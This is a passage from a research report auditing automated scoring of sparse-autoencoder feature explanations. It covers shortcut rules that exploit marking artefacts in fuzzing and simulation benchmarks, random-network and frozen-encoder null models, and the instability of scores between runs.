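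The audit covers four public pipelines: Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, EleutherAI's current delphi scoring code, SAEBench, and the simulation data that OpenAI released in 2023. Three of them contain clues that a rule can use. SAEBench's code also centres its passages on the feature's strongest activation, but its test is a form of detection, so the passages have no marks for a rule to use.

### Counting the marks

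In an active passage, Neuronpedia's fuzzing code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that passage. In each inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the active passages have active tokens on average, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens that the code leaves unmarked in the active passages, so they add marks only to the inactive ones. This differs slightly from Neuronpedia's description of the wrong marks as random tokens, highlighted in "the same proportion" as in active passages.

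One stored run, which Chen chose by a rule intended to find a typical case, shows the effect. It uses GPT-2 Small's feature 24047, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The run has 25 passages, and in these runs 20 are normally active and five inactive. Each active passage has one mark, so only one of its tokens reaches the threshold, while each inactive passage has two marks. Rounding up gives two only if the average number of active tokens is more than one and at most two, so the feature must also be weakly active on another token in some of the active passages. This weak activity is enough to put a second mark on all five inactive passages.

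A judge can get all 25 passages right without reading the explanation if it answers "no" when a passage has two marks and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy would be 1, while a judge that read the explanation and made one mistake on an inactive passage would get 0.90.

Chen ran this rule on 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of specificity and sensitivity, was 0.969. The stored judges, nearly all of them Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.838. Every inactive passage has the expected number of marks by construction, so the rule's specificity is 1. Of the roughly 10,000 active passages, 613 have the same number of marks and are misclassified, so its sensitivity is about 0.94.

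The rule has an advantage over the judges because it uses the number of marks in the inactive passages, which no judge is given. Chen looked for rules that don't need this number. One answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the largest count in the run. Another answers "yes" if the marks form a single unbroken span. A third answers "yes" if the count differs from the most common one in the run, and it scored only 0.173. A low score is expected because most passages are active, so the most common count is usually that of the active passages.

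| Rule | What it needs | GPT-2 runs | Gemma runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count differs from that of inactive passages | The passage's marks and the inactive count | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Count is below the run's largest | The marks on the whole run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | The passage's marks | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Centre token has a mark | The passage's marks | 0.979 | 0.552 |
| Stored judges | The explanation and the marked text | 0.838 | 0.794 |

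The rule about a single span seems the most relevant to real judges. In the code, the judge gets five passages at a time, so it never sees the marks on the whole run, but it could notice scattered marks in any one passage. Chen found the second and third rules in the table after looking at the data, so their scores on that data are biased upward. Chen then tested them unchanged on 500 new features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the judges. The Gemma results are much weaker. They come from only 27 runs on 12 features, the span rule scored below the judges, and the data don't show whether the largest-count rule beats them.

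Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code. The reconstruction looks sound. Chen ran a fixed version of Neuronpedia's scoring code on 2,030 stored runs, and it produced the same marks as the reconstruction on all 50,699 items and put the items in the stored order every time. The order depends on the number of marks, and with that number off by one, the code reproduced the order in only 18% of runs. We still don't know exactly which version of the code Neuronpedia used at the time.

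The current version of delphi has a different fault. It always marks token 24 of a 32-token inactive passage (counting from zero), plus at least one other token. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there, so answering "yes" whenever token 24 is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. An optional setting that centres the passages defeats this rule by putting the peak of active passages at token 24 too, but a rule based on one of the other marks then scores 0.994. Chen built these items locally from delphi's source code rather than taking them from published results.

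Published research relies on code of this kind. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes explanations in a structured language, follows Neuronpedia's implementation for its detection and fuzzing scores. Its tests use longer passages, with equal numbers of active and random ones, and Chen did not audit them. We therefore can't say how well a rule that counts marks would do on them.

### Peaks at the centre of the window

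Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and its code cuts them around the feature's strongest activation. Across the 500 features, 91.3% of active passages peak on the ninth token. In a simulation test, someone could therefore predict 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest without reading anything. That prediction has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations on these passages.

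Chen derives a formula for this score. If the feature is active only on centre tokens, the correlation is

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

where π is the share of tokens that are at the centre, here 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Suppose 20 passages have an activation of 10 at the centre and five have none anywhere. The mean is 8, the standard deviation is 4, κ is 0.5 and r comes to 0.89. Real features score lower because their peaks differ in height and their activity spreads to neighbouring tokens. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula at all.

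Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores for these features, so the result does not undermine any particular published number, but it does affect anyone who uses the stored passages to train or test a simulator. Chen trained a small model on them to predict which tokens are active. With explanations, it scored 0.526 on new features. A copy trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Both scored below the simple prediction based on position, which scored 0.716 on the same passages.

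The centre also matters in fuzzing. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B. This is partly an accident of the code, which resets its random number generator to the same starting value each time, so its wrong marks land in the same places and almost never on the centre. If it drew new positions each time, it would mark the centre of roughly a fifth of the inactive passages. The rule would then score 0.880 and beat the judges on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is too close to half to be convincing. On the Gemma runs, where passages are 127 tokens long and can peak anywhere, the rule scores only 0.552.

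### Telling passages apart

OpenAI's simulation data mix strongly activating passages with random ones. A simulator can therefore get credit for predicting which passages activate the feature, even if it can't predict which tokens do. The data don't, however, give away the activating token by consistently placing it at the centre of the passage.

Chen separates the two kinds of credit. For each passage, take the average true activation and the average predicted activation. The correlation over all tokens is then

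r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. The number η² is the share of the variation in true activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

In the two "bank" passages from the start of the report, the judge predicted 10 on "bank" and 0 on every other word. The true activations were 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8 in "We sat on the bank" and all 0 in "The bank raised its rates". The judge's average prediction is 2 in both passages, so η̂ is zero and the judge gets no credit for telling the passages apart. The within-passage correlation is 0.68 and η is 0.42, so the whole correlation is 0.68 × √(1 − 0.42²) = 0.62. Predicting 2 for every word of the first passage and 0 for every word of the second would score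 exactly η, or 0.42, even though those predictions don't distinguish between words within a passage.

Chen calls this last kind of prediction, which uses the true average of each passage, the sequence-mean oracle. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, it scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator with its explanations. The oracle gets the highest score possible without distinguishing tokens within a passage, but nobody could use it in practice because it needs the true activations. A usable rule comes fairly close, scoring 0.227. It predicts 1 for every token in the five most strongly activating passages, which OpenAI's files list first, and 0 elsewhere. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it can't have used it.

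A simulator can deserve credit for telling passages apart. If an explanation says that a neuron responds to legal documents, a simulator that gives high values to legal documents is using the explanation properly. GPT-4 also did better than the comparison with the oracle suggests. Its within-passage correlation averaged 0.143, so its predictions must have contained some information about individual tokens. But a single score doesn't show how much of it came from telling passages apart and how much from predicting differences between tokens within a passage.

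Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes models of this type, which take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. As a judge on the same 400 neurons and explanations, Jev scored 0.197 to GPT-4's 0.160. Only about 0.010 of the 0.037 difference came from within passages, and 0.027 came from between them. When Chen used rank correlation instead, Jev had no lead (0.074 against GPT-4's 0.083). A reader who saw only the main scores would probably conclude that Jev was clearly better at predicting tokens.

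### Why matched marks bring the rules down to chance

For fuzzing, there is a limit on how well any rule can do from the marks alone. Suppose a rule says "yes" to a share q₊ of active passages and q₋ of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½(q₊ + 1 − q₋), or ½(1 + q₊ − q₋). A rule that only counts marks has to pick a set of counts that get a "yes", so q₊ − q₋ can't be larger than the biggest difference between how often active and inactive passages fall into any one set of counts. Statisticians call this the total variation distance, TV, and the limit is

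balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

For feature 24047, active passages always have one mark and inactive ones always have two, so TV is 1 and a counting rule can score perfectly. If 30% of the active passages had two marks instead of one, TV would be 0.7 and no counting rule could score above 0.85. If the counts had the same distribution in both groups, every counting rule would score exactly 0.5. The same reasoning applies to rules that use the positions of the marks or any other property of them.

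Researchers may be able to fix this by copying the marks for an inactive passage from an active passage of the same length, instead of inventing them. When Chen rebuilt the items for the 500 features this way, the centre rule's score fell from 0.979 to 0.494 and the counting rule's from 0.969 to 0.499.

Matching the marks does not remove clues in the text. If the word "bank" is marked in four of the five passages, the judge could guess that the fifth is the odd one out without reading the explanation. Shuffling the explanations tests for this, because a judge that followed clues in the marks or the text and ignored the explanation would score equally well with the wrong one. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar control in their own pipeline, where the median fuzzing score was 0.51 with random explanations and about 0.76 with real ones.

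### Whether real judges used the clues

A judge may not have used the same clue as a rule that outscores it. Chen checked whether the judges had used these clues by comparing their stored answers on active passages that fit a rule with those on active passages from the same run that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than other active passages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was under four points and could be due to chance. Neither judge was less likely to accept an active passage that had as many marks as the inactive ones, so the number of marks, which is the most accurate clue that doesn't depend on the seed, seems not to have influenced them.

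The result for Gemini is suggestive, but passages with an unmarked centre may also be harder to judge. Llama's much smaller drop on the same passages is some evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out, because the two models may find different passages hard.

A better test is to score the same passages again with matched marks. Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B on the original items and on items repaired this way, keeping the text, order and explanations the same. Its balanced accuracy was 0.861 on the original items and changed by −0.001 on the repaired ones, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003. The clues in the marks therefore contributed almost nothing to this judge's accuracy, although a rule using them could easily have scored higher.

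Chen could not repeat the test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one judge that appeared to follow a clue, because Google had shut it down in June 2026. Its replacement, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher with matched marks. We would expect a judge that had been benefiting from the clues to score lower. But the code could not read the format of a quarter of Gemma's responses, so this result deserves less weight.

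### Rankings and comparisons

Inflated scores would do little harm if every feature's score rose equally, but they could mislead researchers if the clues changed which features or dictionaries scored best. Chen tested this for simulation by having Jev score 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages and again on new passages without the centre clue. Chen fixed the decision rule before running the analysis. If the clue determined the ranking, the stored scores should follow the simple centre prediction more closely than they follow the new scores.

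The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre prediction and 0.732 with the new scores. By the rule fixed in advance, the test did not show that the clue reorders features.

This does not prove that rankings are safe, because we don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering of features. To check the test, Chen planted an artificial centre clue in half of 43 features by repeating the most active token. The test detected harm in none of 200 attempts, but the planted clue raised scores while hardly changing the ranking, so there was little harm to detect.

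Jev's average score was much higher on the stored passages than on the new ones (0.478 against 0.331), and it was higher for 44 of the 49 features. A follow-up experiment suggests that the difference comes from the length of the passages, although it looks like an effect of the centre clue. Chen cut text around the same activations in four ways and had Jev score all the resulting passages.

| Length of passage | Peak at the centre | Peak at a random position |
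|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

Shorter passages raised the score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006. Scores from pipelines with different passage lengths are therefore hard to compare, even if none of the pipelines contains a clue.

One comparison between dictionaries has been tested directly. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for one of 16,000, both trained on Gemma 2 9B. On rebuilt items, the counting rule scores 0.028 higher on the smaller dictionary, so a judge that followed it would have made the published gap look smaller. When Chen scored both dictionaries with Llama 3.1 70B, switching to matched marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, Llama reversed the published order, scoring the smaller dictionary slightly higher with both kinds of marks, though neither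 difference was statistically clear. The marks therefore made little difference to Llama's comparison, but the test can't confirm that the larger dictionary's explanations are better.

Chen also compared explanations written by GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini's explanations scored 0.098 higher on the stored passages and 0.062 higher on the new ones, but the second gap was not statistically significant. Ten passages were too few to identify the best explanation of a single feature. The best explanation differed between two halves of the same test set about as often as it differed between the stored and new sets.

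### Passages without the clues

Removing the centre clue took several attempts. Chen first joined four stored passages together, but this only moved the peaks to the middle of each piece. A prediction based on those positions scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476. Chen discarded a second set of passages before scoring anything because too many of the peaks fell near the ends.

The final version has ten 64-token passages of web text for nearly every feature. Five are random, and the other five each include a token where the feature is active, cut so that this token is equally likely to fall anywhere in the passage. Each chunk of text also had to begin with the special token used to mark the start of GPT-2's input. Without it, the first ordinary token accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, and the recomputed activations barely resembled Neuronpedia's.

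On these random-offset windows, predicting the centre scores 0.003. Jev scores 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. It does better with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features. Most of the 0.331 comes from within passages (0.285), so Jev was using the explanations to pick out tokens. Its advantage over the sequence-mean oracle, which scores 0.166 here, is less certain and is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

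The contrast between real and shuffled explanations is the strongest evidence in the study that a language model judge can read and use an explanation. This evidence doesn't depend much on Jev, whose training data and design TypeSafe AI has not disclosed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But two open models of the same type as Jev did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones on OpenAI's neurons. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) also reports that models of this type, including Jev, tend to follow an answer's name rather than its definition. These results are a reason to run the shuffled control on any new judge before trusting its scores.

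### Four checks for a benchmark

Chen recommends four checks:

- Report the score of the best explanation-free rule beside every judge's score on the same items.
- Cut passages at random offsets, and include the beginning-of-text token when computing activations.
- Give inactive passages marks with the same distribution as those on active passages.
- For simulation, report the within-passage part of the score separately.

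The shuffled control is the only check that needs more calls to the judge, since the judge has to score everything twice, but a sample of features should be enough. It also covers clues in the wording of the passages, which the other checks miss.

Most of the evidence about stored judges comes from a single SAE on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and Chen did not run any current closed language model as a simulator. Newer judges could be better at reading explanations or at noticing patterns in the marks. The first check also depends on which rules people think to include. The rule that worked on delphi's default passages did not work on its centred passages, and Chen found the rule that scored 0.994 on those only after looking at the data.

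## Scores for networks and dictionaries that learned little

Chen tested the scores by removing the explanation. Researchers can also test them by filling part of a network or dictionary with random numbers, explaining and scoring its features in the usual way, and comparing the result with the trained version's score. The randomised version is a null model. If both versions get the same score, the score can't be evidence of anything that only the trained version has.

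The method comes from image classification, where a saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of classifiers with random ones and found that some kinds of map hardly changed. These maps could look convincing by tracing the outline of the object in the picture, which doesn't require a trained classifier.

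Heap and colleagues applied the test to explanation scores by randomising the network and training ordinary SAEs on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a trained network and randomised part of the SAE.

### Scores for random networks

Heap's group used five language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a network reads and adds to. They compared each trained network with four altered versions:

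- a network with random weights that match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input
- "step 0", the network as it was before training began
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives a token a new random vector every time it appears, so that the word "bank" never enters the network the same way twice.

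A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing, using code based on EleutherAI's pipeline. The random networks' results were much closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's. Detection gave similar results.

An appendix lists exact scores for two randomly chosen features from every fourth layer of the largest model, or 16 features per version. The table gives the averages of these scores and of token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens.

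| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, all 16 features | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 24 and 28 | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Random, original embeddings | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Each version's average is based on 16 features, so a difference of up to about 0.08 between two versions could easily be due to chance. The first four averages are therefore indistinguishable, but the noise control's average is far lower.

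The results for the later layers are more worrying. The trained network scores lower there than all three random ones, so a researcher who ranked the networks by these scores might put it last. The averages for layers 24 and 28 cover only four features per version, but Heap and colleagues also note that the trained network's scores seem to decline in later layers in the full sample.

The similarity between trained and random networks held at both model sizes tested when the SAEs were trained on ten times as much text. On Pythia-1B, a tiny dictionary with only four features active per token differed clearly from the normal dictionary on measures of reconstruction, but its features scored about the same. The scores do respond to some failures of training, though. An SAE trained on only 1 million tokens had slightly lower scores in the earliest layers, and its scores fell sharply with depth.

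### Features for single words

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' features were simpler, and used token entropy to check. Take the examples that the explainer sees, and let p_t be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

The measure is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads across more tokens. The published values seem to be rescaled, so they are only useful for comparing features with each other.

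In the trained network, the average entropy of the listed features rises from 0.09 in layers 0 to 8 to 0.47 in layers 12 to 28. In the random networks, it stays below 0.1 in the later layers. One feature from layer 24 of the fully random network activates on the word "vegetables". It has an entropy of zero and a score of 0.96, and its explanation correctly names the word. A feature from layer 20 of the trained network activates on parts of the surnames of actors such as Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90.

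Nine of the 16 trained features have an entropy above 0.4, and four of those score above 0.8. None of the 48 features from random networks has an entropy that high. In the full sample, random-network features that respond to more tokens tend to have worse explanations, and only the trained network has features with both high entropy and high scores.

The size of the dictionaries helps explain why single-word features are so common. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, and the SAE has 64 times as many features, about 262,000, or roughly five for every token in the vocabulary. Even a random network gives a word the same input vector each time, so an SAE this large can devote a feature to each common word. The SAEs for Pythia-70M have about 33,000 features, fewer than one per token. This difference fits the finding that scores rose with model size for every version except the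 noise control. Heap and colleagues speculate that features become more specific as SAEs get larger.

They say the scores miss the "abstractness" of features, and acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure it directly. The noise control has the highest entropy, although its features follow no pattern in the text. Entropy can also be misleadingly low. A feature that is active on "bank" only when it means the side of a river has zero entropy, even though the network must use the context to compute the feature. High entropy together with a high score is therefore a good sign, but low entropy doesn't show that a feature is simple.

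### High scores for doubtful explanations

The "vegetables" explanation deserves its score, but some of the others in the appendix don't seem to. For each feature in the table below, all five listed passages contain the same piece of a word, but the explanation is about something else.

| Network | Shared piece of a word | Explanation, in short | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, including embeddings | "cou", as in "couple" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.946 |
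| Random, original embeddings | "unted", as in "undaunted" | The token "ol" in various words | 0.926 |
| Step 0 | "Sant", as in "Santorini" | Past-tense verb forms | 0.923 |
| Trained | "Kre", as in "Kreiger" | Words starting with "Re", often about repetition or return | 0.961 |

These features may also respond to other tokens that the explainer saw but that are missing from the five passages. This seems to happen elsewhere in the appendix, where the listed passages for one feature are about literature or Palestinians, but its explanation mentions "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". But if an explanation covers only some of a feature's tokens, the judge should reject passages containing the other tokens, and the score should fall.

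The judge may also have noticed the repeated token and rejected the odd passage without relying on the explanation. This clue would be especially strong for single-word features, which are common in random networks. The noise control can't rule this out, because its features don't repeatedly activate on the same token. The control does suggest that the number and position of the marks did little to help the judge, since the same code marked its passages and the judge still did no better than chance. Scoring the features again with shuffled explanations would show how much the repeated words contribute. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the random networks' success comes from accurate explanations.

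### Dictionaries with random parts

In an SAE, the encoder vectors determine when each feature is active, and the decoder vectors are the features' directions. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions are random and never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started
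- a frozen encoder, whose vectors are random and never change, so that training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers scored 200 features from each dictionary, all trained on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A separate copy of the model then used the description to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature and half of which were random. For BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary version and 0.88 for the version with a soft-frozen decoder. The paper's abstract rounds the soft-frozen score to 0.87.

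The result is less surprising than it looks because an explanation describes when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, and the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder had its encoder trained without restriction. The SAE with the frozen encoder is a better null model for explanation scores, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would give 0.5. This is much worse, but still more than we might expect from random vectors, probably because a trained network gives related words similar activations, so a random direction will sometimes pick out a group of them. Korznikov and colleagues found sensible descriptions among the restricted SAEs' features, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", but they took these examples from the highest-scoring features.

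The explanation scores also come from a single training run of each SAE. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 200 features each has a standard error of 0.01. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 would then be hard to distinguish from noise, even before accounting for variation between training runs, which can't be measured from one run. The test is also weak at detecting overly broad explanations when the inactive passages are chosen at random.

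The paper's other evaluations, based on three runs, measure reconstruction, how well features predict labelled concepts, and how well they work for editing the model's answers. The ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing, so the paper's description of the restricted SAEs as matching the ordinary ones is too strong.

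### How far a soft-frozen decoder can move

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves a lot of room. It corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. At the limit, the trained direction d is

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training chooses u. In Gemma 2 2B, these directions have 2,304 dimensions, and the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in size. If training points u towards the direction that the network uses for some concept, d can have a similarity of about 0.6 with the concept, roughly 30 times what we would expect by chance.

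Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can't learn real features. They calculate that the chance of a given direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The direction of a given concept is therefore almost certainly outside the region the decoder can reach, so no feature can match it exactly. But the calculation doesn't rule out partial matches, and a similarity of 0.6 might be enough for a useful feature.

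Their own measurements suggest that the decoder learns a great deal within the limit. The table shows the share of the variance in the network's activations that each BatchTopK SAE reconstructs. All the SAEs started from the same kind of random directions.

| Decoder | Largest angle it can move | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0° | 0.430 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 |
| Soft-frozen at 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 |
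| Soft-frozen at 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 |
| Unrestricted | No limit | 0.852 |

Letting the decoder vectors move by up to 37 degrees closes 84% of the gap between a frozen decoder and an unrestricted one, and even a limit of 18 degrees closes 62%. An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder therefore learns most of what an ordinary SAE does, at least for reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues reran the concept prediction and editing evaluations at the stricter limits, but not the explanation scores.

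They chose the 0.8 limit because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay near their starting points for a while. After 5% of its training, one unrestricted SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This is a good reason to doubt that an SAE must find the network's own features to reconstruct well. It is weaker evidence about explanation scores, since the encoder was learning too.

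### Differences that inspection and scores can detect

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a clear difference between a trained network and a random one. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer language model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations for these that made much sense. They concluded, from inspecting the features rather than comparing automated scores, that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

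The finding is consistent with the results on Pythia. Both studies found that random networks produce many single-word features, and a difference that people can see in the features may not appear in the average score. Trained and random networks had similar scores even in Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Heap's group tested. We don't know whether scores would have separated the two one-layer networks, because the experiments differ in other ways. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the neurons inside the layer. Heap's group used the residual stream, which carries each token's input vector forward and should make single-word features easier to find. The judge that scored features from Bricken's trained network also had a harder task than fuzzing. It predicted activations for 540 tokens per feature, drawn from random text and from the feature's whole range of activity, and the scores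 were weighted to correct for the extra active examples.

Scores can distinguish some trained networks from others. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few of its neurons to be active at once. GPT-4o mini explained 100 of the sparse model's neurons, then used the explanations to sort passages that activated each neuron from passages that didn't, with an average accuracy of 0.866. A conventional model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and one with as many neurons as the sparse model scored 0.667. The paper attributes the improvement to sparsity, which seems right. But the Pythia results show that sparse features can score well even in an untrained network, so the high score isn't evidence of what the sparse model learned. The natural comparison would be a copy of the sparse model with random weights.

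### True explanations of untrained networks

The main reply to these results is that a random network's features can have true explanations. Language is already sparse, because each position in a text holds only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens, and random weights may preserve this. Heap and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz + noise

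where z is a long list of mostly zero values, such as which word is present, and D holds a direction for each of them. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The sparse list z stays the same, but new directions replace the old ones. An SAE that recovers z will find features for the same words as before.

Real networks also apply nonlinear steps, so the argument isn't a proof. In experiments, passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct from a few features, which suggests that random networks can even add sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. The noise control shows that consistency matters too. It uses trained weights, but its features are unexplainable because the same word enters the network differently each time.

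If this reply is right, the score of 0.96 for the "vegetables" feature accurately measures how well the description matches the feature, because the explainer described the feature correctly and the judge applied the description correctly. But a reader would be wrong to take a high average score as evidence that the network learned the concepts in its explanations, since the network that produced this feature had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion, and say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

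The reader isn't always to blame, however. If the judge did accept "polite expressions of gratitude" for a feature that responds to "cou" because the marked tokens matched each other, the judge and the test are at fault. Averaging is a separate problem, because a dictionary full of single words and one full of abstract concepts can have the same average score.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely score random networks alongside trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted SAEs on the same data as any new design, with several runs where possible. For explanation scores, the frozen encoder and the random network seem the most useful comparisons. A clear gap between their scores and those of the fully trained versions would show that training made the features easier to explain. A result with no gap is harder to interpret, because a trained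 network may have replaced features for single words with more abstract ones that are harder to describe.

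## What happens when the scoring is repeated

A researcher who scores the same features again, with new passages or a different explainer, will get somewhat different numbers. This matters for comparing two dictionaries if the average score changes, and for choosing features to study if the scores of individual features change. Van der Ben and colleagues mostly studied individual features and found their scores very unstable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, studied averages and found one that hardly changed.

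### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose a researcher scores four features twice. The table shows one first run and two invented versions of the second.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2, stable version | Run 2, unstable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The average is the same every time, so it can't tell the two versions apart. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

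ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' long-run averages, and σ²_within is the variance of a feature's scores around its own average. The ICC is 0.86 in the stable version and 0.14 in the unstable one. An estimated ICC can fall below zero if the features' averages are closer together than noise alone would make them. Van der Ben's group treats 0.75 or more as good and under 0.5 as poor.

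Top-k overlap measures whether the same features rank highest when the scoring is repeated. It is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. The top two in the first run are A and B. In the stable version they are A and B again, so the overlap is 1. In the unstable version they are A and D, so the overlap is 1/3. Two random lists of k features out of N have an expected overlap of about k/(2N − k), which is also 1/3 here. Dividing the overlap by this expected value gives the lift, which is 3 in the stable version and 1 in the unstable one. A lift of 1 is no better than chance.

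A variance decomposition extends the idea behind the ICC to several causes of variation. It models each score as an overall average plus separate effects for factors such as the feature, the corpus and the sample of passages, then estimates how much of the variance each effect accounts for.

### New passages change individual scores

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

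- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the random draw, which picked ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages, five times over
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation, using three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. The metrics were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on the passages with high ratings. Each cell in the table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

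| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The results for random draws are the most troubling, because a feature's score should not depend on which of its strong passages the code happened to pick. The top-ten lists also changed with the draw. For simulation and detection, the lists from two draws shared less than one feature on average. When only the wording of the explanation changed, two top-ten lists for detection on Pythia typically shared nine features.

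The judge scored every paraphrase on the same passages, which probably explains much of the contrast. A high ICC under paraphrase shows that the judge gives similar wordings similar scores, but those scores may still depend on the particular passages as much as on the feature. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, and a judge may score its own rewordings more consistently. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia stayed high for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

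Each draw also produced a new explanation, but differences between explanations don't seem to account for the variation in scores. In all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature as algebraic equations and variable assignments, or something very close. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Across all the features, explanations stayed similar even when scores varied widely, so researchers can't check the stability of scores by comparing explanations.

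### What a low ICC can mean

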